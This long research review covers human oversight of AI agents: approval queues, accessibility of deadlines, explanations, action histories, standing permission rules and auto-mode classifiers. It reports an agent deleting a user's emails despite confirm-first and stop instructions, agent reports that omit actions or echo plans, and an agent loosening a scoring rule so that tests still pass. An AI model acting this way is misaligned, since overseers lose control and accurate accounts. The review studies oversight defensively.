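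People can also respond to prompts much faster. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant. Those who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. At that rate, 50 prompts would take less than seven minutes. But these prompts described each action in plain language and involved no real accounts, and an average reader reads only about 32 words in 8 seconds. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how long someone needs to review a shell command or a log.

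### When one overseer can't keep up with several agents

Fifty prompts spread over a day are a nuisance. Whether they become unmanageable depends on how quickly they arrive. If λ is the number of prompts per hour and *s* is the average review time in hours, the share of the overseer's time that they take up is:

ρ = λ × *s*

When ρ is greater than 1, an hour's prompts take more than an hour to review, and nobody can keep up however hard they work. Waits become long well before that, because prompts arrive in bunches. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, applies a standard formula from queueing theory to requests for human approval. For a single overseer, with prompts that arrive at random and review times that vary widely, it reduces to:

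average wait before review = ρ × *s* ÷ (1 − ρ)

Suppose each agent asks 20 times an hour and the average review takes 38.6 seconds.

| Agents | Prompts per hour | Share of overseer's time | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21% | 11 seconds |
| 2 | 40 | 43% | 29 seconds |
| 3 | 60 | 64% | 70 seconds |
| 4 | 80 | 86% | about 4 minutes |
| 5 | 100 | 107% | keeps growing |

The fourth agent adds as much work as the third did, but it more than triples the wait. Five agents create about 64 minutes of review work every hour. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output in institutions, calculates the next period's backlog as the current backlog plus new work, minus the reviewer's capacity, with a minimum of zero. By this rule, the backlog would grow by a little over four minutes an hour and reach about 35 minutes after an eight-hour day without a break.

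At 16.3 seconds a review, the same person could handle ten agents with an average wait of about two and a half minutes. That makes the conventional prompt look attractive to a manager who wants each person to oversee more agents, but people who saw it approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

These sums don't account for agents that stop and wait for an answer before sending another request. Five such agents can never have more than five prompts outstanding, so the backlog doesn't keep growing, but the agents spend more of their time idle. The queue can grow without limit only if agents carry on with other work while their requests are pending, or if new jobs keep arriving regardless.

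The example also assumes that the overseer has no other work. Someone who can spare only 15 minutes an hour could review 23 prompts at 38.6 seconds each, barely more than one agent produces in an hour. Someone who needs 80 seconds a prompt, like the slower listener above, could review 45 in a full hour.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The limit would have to be based on each reviewer's own review time, since one based on the average would overload the people who need longest. *ZeroGate* (2026), another proposed design for controlling agents, points out that no ordering of requests can prevent a backlog when demand stays above capacity. Taking the most urgent request first may leave less urgent ones waiting indefinitely.

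*Queue & AI* (2026) models a team whose AI tools reduce the average human time per task but occasionally produce a failure that takes a long time to fix. Everyone else's work queues behind the repair, so the average wait can rise even though the average task is shorter. Someone overseeing agents would face the same problem if 49 prompts took a few seconds each and the fiftieth took half an hour.

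### What people leave out when time is short

An overseer with too little time can miss the deadline or check less. Checking less is tempting because nobody else sees it. *Queue & AI* finds that it can even be rational for a team whose attention is scarce, if review takes more time than it saves by catching errors. This result concerns total working time, however, and an agent's mistake may harm someone outside the team.

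*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) connects the problem to dual-process theory in psychology, which distinguishes quick, automatic judgments from slow, deliberate ones. Effective oversight needs deliberate judgment, but a tight deadline leaves time mainly for automatic judgments, such as recognising a familiar file name or trusting an agent that was right the last twenty times.

How much accuracy overseers lose under a deadline is much less certain. Hossain and colleagues and Yan compared interfaces but didn't vary the time people had, so we can't tell from their timings how the same people would do with half as long. People with a full log took longer and approved fewer unsafe requests than people with a plain prompt, but they also had better information. The earlier study of RLHF gave evaluators a fixed time for each task, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a deadline either.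 A useful experiment would give people the same prompts with no time limit, a generous limit and a tight limit, and include people who read or respond slowly.

Drivers of partly automated cars face a harsher version of the problem. When the automation reaches its limits, the driver has to look up, understand what is happening and take control, possibly within seconds, because the car can't stop on a motorway while they think. Someone overseeing an agent as it acts is in a similar position, and a person with slow or limited movement may have trouble with both tasks. But drivers' response times would be a poor basis for approval deadlines, because drivers look at a road and use controls they know well, while an overseer may have to read a log and open a file. Software can also usually stop partway through a task without causing an accident.

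### What happens when nobody answers

The same late answer can be harmless or disastrous depending on what the agent does in the meantime.

An agent that waits indefinitely gives slow overseers the most protection, at the cost of delaying the task and anyone else involved in it.

If software treats an expired prompt as a refusal, it blocks useful actions as well as dangerous ones. This mainly disadvantages people who answer slowly. An agent can do very little for a switch user whose prompts keep expiring. A refusal halfway through a task can also do harm, for example if the agent has cancelled one hotel booking and needs permission to make the next.

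Treating silence as approval is much worse, because it removes the check for people who couldn't complete it in time and for anyone who was asleep or in another room. *ZeroGate* rules this out and requires any request whose deadline can't be met to be deferred with notice, rejected or passed to someone else.

Some agents act without waiting for approval and rely on the overseer to interrupt them. *SARC* compares the expected wait for a human with the time in which the action can still be undone. If the wait is longer, asking a person is too slow to be a safeguard, and the system needs more reviewers, fewer requests, a ban on that kind of action or refusal by default. The same test applies to an individual overseer. If an email service lets people recall a message for 30 seconds, someone who needs 50 seconds to check it can't rely on recalling it.

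Users can have trouble finding out which of these behaviours an agent has. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly showed how agents reached their tools, but only six clearly showed where a person or rule could stop the agent. Developers may have controls that they don't describe publicly, but without a description, someone who reads slowly often can't find out in advance whether an agent will wait for them.

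### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, set an agent called OpenClaw to work on her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages anyway. "I couldn't stop it from my phone", she wrote in a post quoted in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026). She had to run to the computer where the agent was working. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that her screenshots showed her ordering the agent to stop by instant message. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* (Windows Central).

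Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it did well enough to earn her trust. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that she thought the size of her real inbox had triggered compaction, in which an agent's software replaces part of a long session with a shorter version so that the model has room to continue. If the shorter version left out the instruction to ask first, the model no longer had that instruction. This is Yue's own explanation, and it is plausible.

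The incident is unusual because the overseer did almost everything right. Yue noticed the deletions, understood them, judged correctly that they should stop and said so at once, but her instruction had no effect. An instruction in a chat, including a message to stop, restrains an agent only if the model still has it in its context and follows it. A control that shuts down the agent's program or withdraws its access to the mailbox doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

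Yue was also an expert who could run to another room. Someone who uses a wheelchair might have taken longer to reach the computer, and someone on a train couldn't have reached it. If an agent deleted one message a second, the average reader in the one-minute example above would lose 50 messages before answering, and the slower listener would lose 80. A stop control that worked immediately, from any device and without any reading, would cut both losses to a few messages.

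### Which time limits could wait for a slow overseer

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines have a rule about deadlines, success criterion 2.2.1. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable (Level A)* gives its purpose as making sure that users have enough time to complete tasks. For each time limit that the content sets, the user must be able to do at least one of the following:

- turn the limit off before encountering it
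- adjust it beforehand to at least ten times the default
- extend it at least ten times, with a warning and at least 20 seconds in which to do so through a simple action, such as pressing the space bar.

An approval prompt with a 60-second default could therefore comply by letting users choose any limit up to ten minutes, which would be ample for everyone in the example above. The option to extend demands more of users, because they also have to notice and answer the warning. If the highlight moves every 1.5 seconds, a switch user can reach only the first 13 controls in 20 seconds. Someone listening to the request may have to stop halfway through, answer the warning and then find their place again. For approval prompts, turning the limit off is usually better.

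The criterion doesn't apply if the time limit is a required part of a real-time event such as an auction, if extending the limit would invalidate the activity, or if the limit is longer than 20 hours. These exceptions cover some of the common agent tasks below but not others.

| Task awaiting approval | Source of the time limit | What 2.2.1 would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a report or deleting old files | The agent's own timer, if it has one | The user can turn the limit off |
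| Booking a fare that an airline holds for ten minutes | The airline | The agent can remove its own timer but can't extend the fare |
| Bidding in a live auction | The auction | The real-time exception applies |
| Approving a request that expires after a day | The agent's own timer | The 20-hour exception applies |

Most requests to send, delete, install or edit something belong in the first row. They have deadlines only because a developer chose to set them, so the developer could remove them with little downside.

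Compliance wouldn't give a slow overseer more time for the fare or the auction. The overseer could instead decide before the time limit starts, for instance by setting a maximum bid the evening before. Even the 20-hour exception could exclude someone who is too ill to look at a screen at all for two days, and an agent that treated their silence as approval would act without them.

It's less clear what the criterion requires of an agent that keeps working while someone watches. The agent never showed Yue a prompt, so there was no countdown for her to extend. The time she had to save each message depended on how fast the agent was deleting them.

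## Explanations, summaries and action histories

Removing a deadline gives a slow overseer more time to check an action, and a good account of the action could make the check quicker. Agents already explain why they want to do something, summarise what they have done, or show an action history, the record of their steps. Despite developers' hopes, this material often doesn't reduce overreliance (accepting an AI system's output or action when it is wrong), because checking an explanation also takes work.

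### When an explanation saves work

An explanation helps an overseer catch mistakes only if checking it takes less effort than checking the action. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in a maze task with 731 people. A simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one of four possible exits for each maze. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

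The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest mazes, where finding the exit alone was hard, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same route but worked no better than giving no explanation, because people had to trace them step by step. In another version, the route turned blue where it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong suggestions. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

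Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, though not necessarily consciously. A simple version of the trade-off is that checking pays off if:

*b* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *b* is the chance that the request is bad, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal it, *L* is the loss if it goes through, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose one request in 1,000 is bad, a check catches 80% of bad requests, and each one that gets through takes ten hours to repair. A check then saves 29 seconds on average, so a 40-second check isn't worth the overseer's time. An explanation that cuts the check to 20 seconds makes it worthwhile. Someone who takes twice as long needs 80 seconds without the explanation and 40 seconds with it, so they still lose time by checking. (These figures are invented and count only the overseer's own time. If the harm falls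 on someone else, the overseer has even less reason to check.)

The effort required also depends on how a person reads, so an explanation that saves work for sighted people may not save any for screen reader users. A blind overseer can't use a highlighted route, and the nearest spoken equivalent is the list of directions, which didn't help even people who could see the maze.

Explanations work unusually well for mazes because anyone can see when a line goes through a wall. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues) studied explanations that show which features of a case influenced the AI. These reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones, the opposite of the maze result. The two results are compatible if "hard" means different things in each. A big maze takes a lot of work to check, but the person knows what a mistake looks like. A list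 of features won't help much if the person doesn't know enough to recognise a mistake. A lay user asked to let an agent run a script "to install dependencies" also lacks that knowledge.

### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements.

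Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. The think-first designs made others click a button to see them, choose an ingredient themselves before seeing the AI's choice, or wait 30 seconds. When the AI was wrong, the results were:

| Help from the AI | Found the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | not applicable |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
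| Think-first designs | 27% | 48% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who had to think first did much better than those given an ordinary explanation, but still worse than those who never saw the suggestion. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, people were about as accurate with the think-first designs (57%) as with the ordinary ones (56%). The gain on wrong suggestions therefore probably came with some loss on right ones. With an agent, that would mean overseers refusing more good requests.

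The benefits also varied between people. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Among high scorers, the think-first designs cut the share who followed the AI's wrong choice from 77% to 57%. Among low scorers, the share fell from 50% to 37%, a difference that could be due to chance. Low scorers still benefited, because both groups found the right ingredient much more often. Need for cognition measures motivation rather than ability, so these results don't show how well the designs would work for people with cognitive disabilities.

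The later *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports a similar pattern in a larger experiment on scepticism towards ChatGPT's answers. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes a gentler method, in which people see only part of an explanation and have to work out the rest. In two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, partial explanations reduced overreliance. But *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), in its review of earlier research, concludes that interventions of this kind reduce overreliance without making people better at telling when to rely on the AI.

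A think-first approval prompt for the invoice agent could begin with the question "What may the agent send to the auditor?" and then show the request. This would remind the overseer of the instruction they need in order to refuse. But typing "only the summary totals" could take someone using a single switch more than two minutes, while choosing from three options would be much quicker. A compulsory 30-second wait would use up half of a one-minute limit, and would be pointless for someone whose screen reader takes that long anyway.

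### Quotations work better than arguments

The content of an explanation matters as well as the effort it takes to read. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

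Both shorter forms made checking faster. People given the three paragraphs judged about as accurately as people given the full article, but those given the written explanation missed more errors. Irons and colleagues found preliminary signs that this problem was worse for complicated answers, and they suggest the full article may be best for those.

A model told to justify the answer wrote the explanations. When the answer was wrong, the model sometimes explained why it was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. A model told to look for errors might therefore have helped more. But an agent that explains its own request usually argues for it, as this model did.

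*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) was more favourable to explanations. Participants checked an AI's verdicts on factual claims and had access to the underlying evidence. Explanations did not increase overreliance compared with no explanation, and participants often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. Those who said they relied more on the AI used the explanations more, while those who said they relied less used the evidence more. It's unclear whether the evidence made people more sceptical or sceptical people were more likely to look at it.

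In an approval prompt, the actual content of the file or message is like a quotation, and the agent's reason for sending it is like an argument. An overseer needs the content to check the reason. But providing evidence isn't enough if nobody opens it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate.

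### Three studies of one agent's action history

An action history contains a lot of evidence, but the overseer has to find the relevant part. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people used the existing history, which listed every action with summaries and screenshots. They found it long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Participants noticed this in three of the six.

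The second study compared three hand-made summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's process. A "citation" summary explained the answer in text with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, for example that nobody wanted guest passes. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each design came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. The interviews suggest another explanation: people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible plan ("find the prices, then compare them") without showing that one of the prices was made up.

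For the third study, the researchers linked a specification to the full history. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had apparently met it, a yellow question mark if its status was unknown, or a red cross if it was contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with this design and four with the original history. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

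*g* = (average with the new design − average with the old design) ÷ standard deviation × a correction for small samples

For example, people who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 271 seconds with the old design and 230 with the new one. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by a standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives −0.67, which the correction changes to −0.65. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, regardless of sign.

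| Measure | Old design | New design | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy on all tasks | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The first two intervals include zero, so the new design may have made no difference to speed or accuracy. The third interval only just excludes zero.

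The improvement in accuracy is only two judgements out of 48, from 35 correct to 37. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each design, so both extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers. The new design didn't help participants catch more errors, but it did make them more confident about the 11 they missed.

The ticks may partly explain the problem. The researchers wrote the specification by hand but based it on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick. An overseer who wants to save time will naturally look at the ticks first. The design therefore made it easier to check whether the agent's claims were consistent with each other, but didn't always make it easier to check whether they were true.

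### Showing the consequence of an action

Hossain and colleagues addressed a related problem, in which a request looks harmless but depends on an earlier action. In their invoice example, the request to send report.csv doesn't show that an earlier step filled the file with raw invoice rows.

Hossain and colleagues find such connections with a recorder that the agent can't edit. When the agent creates a file, the recorder notes which earlier files went into it, and it keeps that history for any copies. The prompt then shows the user's original instruction, the exact action and a short statement of the consequence, in this case that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and would go to the auditor. The overseer can open the events behind the statement, but the prompt doesn't tell them whether to refuse.

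The researchers compared this design with three others. Each of 80 volunteers used one of the four designs to judge 12 requests, six of which were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
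| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

(A higher workload score means that people found the task more demanding.)

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last two designs contained the same facts, so the difference between them shows the effect of organising those facts. After adjustment, the organised version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Organising the facts probably helps, but a larger study could find no benefit. The evidence that it saves time is a little stronger. It didn't make the work noticeably less demanding, since people still had to read the facts and think about them.

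Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe requests are. If one request in 100 is unsafe and we treat the medians as averages, reading the full log instead of the short description would add about 37 minutes of work per 100 requests and prevent 0.225 unsafe approvals. Each prevented approval would therefore take about two hours and 45 minutes of extra work, or about an hour and a half with the organised version. Most people would spend that long to protect a customer list but not to avoid a badly named file. The true figures are probably higher, because habituation would make people less careful when unsafe requests were rare.

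The design also did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the organised version, the same number as with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

A true statement about where a file came from can also leave doubt about what it contains. A file of summary totals is built from raw invoice rows too, because the agent had to add them up. "Built from raw invoice rows" should make the overseer suspicious, but "contains the amount and date of every invoice" would remove the doubt. To produce the second description, the software would have to inspect the file itself as well as its history.

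The participants saw only correct consequence statements. In a separate test, the system that finds the consequences detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and marked the other six as having too little evidence. Nobody has yet tested whether people notice when a statement is wrong or missing, and the Microsoft results suggest they might not.

### What an agent's own report leaves out

Most overseers get a summary that the agent wrote itself. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries with the recorded actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. The agents made 355,942 tool calls, and their final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A model given only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even though it just had to name types of action, such as reading or editing.

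The one-in-eleven figure probably makes the reports look worse than they are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim to at most one action, so "I updated all the tests" would count as mentioning one edit even if there were ten. A useful report also has to leave things out, since few people want to read about every file the agent opened. But it may leave out the one action the user would have objected to. About 0.3% of the actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. If reports mentioned actions at random, they would omit ten out of eleven of these commands. Agents presumably mention major actions more often than that, but the overall rate doesn't show how much more often.

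More worryingly, the study also found that reports mentioned about the same share of the agent's actions whether or not the user later had to correct the agent, so a developer can't treat a report that omits many actions as a warning sign. Also, the further an agent strayed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. For example, an agent that planned to "reconcile the invoices and email the totals" might report much the same thing after emailing every row instead. The study doesn't show how often reports contain false claims, because the language model the researchers used to check them accepted many claims that a human checker rejected.

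A better summary would pick out the decisions that the user might want to change. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that groups the evidence in a long coding session by activity and links related activities. In one example, an agent replaces a strict scoring rule with a looser one. All the existing tests still pass, but the scores now mean something different. Eight AI models generally found such decisions more reliably with the organised evidence than with the original material, though not in every setting. The main experiments measured how well models read the evidence, so they don't show that people would catch more errors. But a model that finds these decisions could still put them at the top of the summary.

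### Explanations for people who listen

Some newer tools for action histories are very visual. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws an agent's work as branches and highlights errors in red. One user saw from the drawing that the agent had finished its research but failed to turn it into a web page. A screen reader can't give a blind user the same quick overview, so they would need the errors as a list, each linked to the step where it happened.

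Turning a picture into words solves only part of the problem. *From Plots to Words* (2026) describes software that explains a forecast and its uncertainty in text, using data from the forecasting model instead of a chart, so the user isn't given a description of a picture they can't inspect. The software's developers call it a foundation for accessible explanations and say they haven't tested it with blind people. *The Perceptual Gap* (2026) raises the harder problem of how someone can dispute an AI's mistake when they can't perceive what it is describing.

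For *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six screen reader users about AI tools, including apps that describe photographs. When the AI made a mistake, participants often blamed themselves for a badly lit or badly aimed picture. An overseer who blames themselves for an agent's mistake may rewrite their instruction when they should question the agent. Sakib and colleagues recommend telling the user, at each step of an agent's task, whether a problem came from the input or the model.

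One participant wanted a short description first, with an option to hear more. This suits speech because, at 150 words per minute, a 600-word log takes four minutes to hear and a 30-word statement of the consequence takes 12 seconds. But order matters more in speech than on a screen. The design by Hossain and colleagues puts the consequence just above the buttons, where a sighted person will easily see it, but a listener may never hear it if the screen reader starts at the Approve button. The dialog should therefore announce the consequence first. The supporting events also need their own links or headings, like the options in Morae's forms, so that a listener can find two entries without going through the whole log.

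Participants also liked to ask follow-up questions. One described asking an AI whether a shirt was really red, and the AI apologised and called it maroon. The AI may have been correcting a real mistake, but AI models also sometimes change their answer just because a user sounds doubtful. Another participant scanned a can's barcode and compared the result with the AI's description. This is a better check because the barcode doesn't depend on how the AI interprets the picture. To check an agent's work in a similar way, a user could look at a shop's order confirmation or the copy of an email in the Sent folder.

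These interviews involved only six people and mostly covered descriptions rather than actions, so they can suggest designs for agents but can't show which ones work.

### Plain-language and easy-read explanations

People with low literacy or a cognitive disability may need different words as well as a better order. Plain language uses familiar words and short sentences and puts the main point early. Easy read is simpler still, usually with one idea per sentence and often a picture beside it. It is mainly for people with learning disabilities.

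Making a text easier and making it shorter are different things. Here are three ways to word the invoice request:

| Version | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened | Send the invoice report to the auditor? | 7 |
| Plain language | Send this file to the auditor? It lists every invoice. You told the agent to send only the totals. | 19 |
| Easy read | The agent wants to send a file to the person who checks your accounts. The file shows every invoice. You said: send only the totals. Do you want to send this file? | 32 |

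The shortened version is the quickest to read, and its only difficult word is perhaps "auditor". It is also the most dangerous, because it leaves out both facts that the overseer needs in order to refuse. The other versions keep both. The easy-read version is the longest, partly because it replaces "auditor" with "the person who checks your accounts". That description might fit two people, but giving the recipient's name would remove the ambiguity.

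A language model can write versions like these automatically, but it can also drop small words that affect the meaning. If "send only the totals" becomes "send the totals", the instruction no longer rules out sending the invoices as well. An overseer who can't read the original has little chance of noticing. The safest approach is to take the essential facts from a record that the agent can't change. These facts include the action, the recipient, the contents, the user's instruction and whether the action can be undone. The software can then check that every version includes them. Each version should also link to the original, so that the overseer or someone they trust can compare the two.

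Plain wording doesn't guarantee understanding. Android's heading "Services that cost you money" made people think that an app could charge their credit card. Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a plain-language or easy-read version, so their results don't show how much either would help. The comparison by Hossain and colleagues would be a good model for such a test. Researchers could change only the wording, not the facts, and include people with learning disabilities and people who read with difficulty. They would need to count refusals of safe requests as well as approvals of unsafe ones, because a frightening easy-read prompt could stop harmful actions simply by making people refuse everything.

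## Rules set in advance, automated reviewers and undo

Even a well-worded approval prompt takes effort to answer, and an agent may send fifty in an afternoon. Developers have tried three ways to ask less often. The user can set standing rules before the work starts, a second AI model can review actions in the user's place, or the software can limit the harm from mistakes by confining the agent or reversing what it does. The user still has to predict what the agent will try when writing rules, say clearly what they want when relying on a reviewer, and spot mistakes in time when relying on undo.

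### Four rules for a simulated day

A rule such as "never delete anything" doesn't require the user's attention when the agent tries to delete something, so it ought to suit someone who reads slowly or is away from the screen. Yan tested standing rules with 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry. They supervised the same scripted assistant through one day of email, calendar and travel tasks. It attempted 11 actions that the tasks required and seven that overreached, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

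One group of 34 people decided whether to allow or deny each action. A second group of 44 had a model that allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to them, including all seven overreach actions. The remaining 35 people set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fitted none of these categories and ran automatically. The wording of the prompts was the same for all three groups.

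| | Approved every action | Model referred some actions | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

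The rules did little because most of them sent the decision back to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules sent them 199 overreach requests, and they approved 133. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule, so participants had individually approved nine-tenths of the overreach that went through.

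Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything useful. But only 10 of the 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and gave up that protection. They couldn't have known which actions would come up that day, and keeping the decision open probably looked like the careful choice.

### Why the rules may have weakened protection

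Yan didn't collect participants' reasons, so any explanation is partly a guess. The categories were so broad that "spend money" covered both the lounge pass and the airport ride the user had requested, which made both "allow" and "never" unattractive. That helps explain why people chose "ask", but not why they then approved so much.

The 66.8% partly reflects who saw the prompts. People who strongly objected to an action could rule it out in advance and never see a request for it, so those who did answer were more willing to allow it. This can't explain the overall gap, because the 39.6% in the table includes everything the "never" rules blocked.

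Another possibility is that people who had chosen "ask" took the prompt as a sign that the safeguard was working, and so were less suspicious of the request itself. Before the simulation, participants had said how they would want the assistant to handle examples of the same actions. Of the 35 rule-writers, 17 later approved at least one action that they had said should never happen. They may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the details.

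Some of the overreach was arguably just helpful. Of the people asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Without that action, the approval rates are 32% for that group and 61% for the people with rules, so the call alone doesn't explain the result.

The study has a single author, lasted about 11 minutes per person and put nobody's real money or messages at risk. The software first assigned people to groups at random, but Yan later recruited more people for the rules group alone, and they made up 19 of its 35 members. In case these later recruits differed from the others and made the comparison unfair, Yan repeated the analysis with only the 94 people assigned at random. The gap grew to 25.0 points, although the interval was wide (9.8 to 40.2) because only 16 of those people had written rules. Late recruitment therefore doesn't seem to have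 created the effect. The study still can't show which feature of the rules design caused it, because the groups also differed in when they decided and how many requests they saw.

Standing rules could still save time. The rules group spent roughly 98 of its 129 seconds on prompts and the other 31 or so writing the rules. On a second day, with the rules already in place, people would spend about 98 seconds, compared with 142 for those who approve everything. They would also answer seven fewer prompts, which would save a switch user who takes 15 seconds per answer nearly two minutes.

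It is harder to write a rule that decides some cases without asking the user and is still narrow enough for the user to accept. Yan suggests that software could propose rules based on past decisions. After a user approves several messages to a roommate, for example, the software could offer to allow messages to that roommate and keep asking about everyone else. A lay user can judge that rule more easily than one that covers "send or publish information", because they have seen the kind of message it allows.

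### Rules that are too broad, or hard to take back

Programmers tend to make the opposite mistake and allow too much. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. It says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules such as "allow anything that starts with `python`", which amounts to much the same thing because a Python program can do almost anything. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had the `python` rule. One person's settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

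Software also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan built a separate program that sorts tools into categories from their descriptions, and simulated a "never" rule for each category. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools the rules should have blocked. Someone who has chosen "never delete" may reasonably stop watching for deletions, which makes such a mistake worse than having no rule.

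People also change their minds about permissions, but only six of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke one later. When they reopened an old session in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, it still had its access to a folder. As far as they could tell, users could permanently remove that access only through the operating system, if it allowed this, or by uninstalling the app.

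### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode hands most of these decisions to a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. It is now the standard starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. Each action goes through a fixed sequence, and the first step that applies decides the outcome:

1. **The user's own rules.** A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule produces a prompt and an "allow" rule lets it through. Auto mode sets aside "allow" rules that are broad enough to run any code, such as the `python` rule.
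2. **Reading and editing.** Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the working folder without review. The exceptions include certain protected files and the agent's first attempt to read something outside the folder, which produces a prompt.
3. **The classifier.** It reviews almost everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. **A block.** If the classifier refuses, the agent receives a reason and can try another approach.

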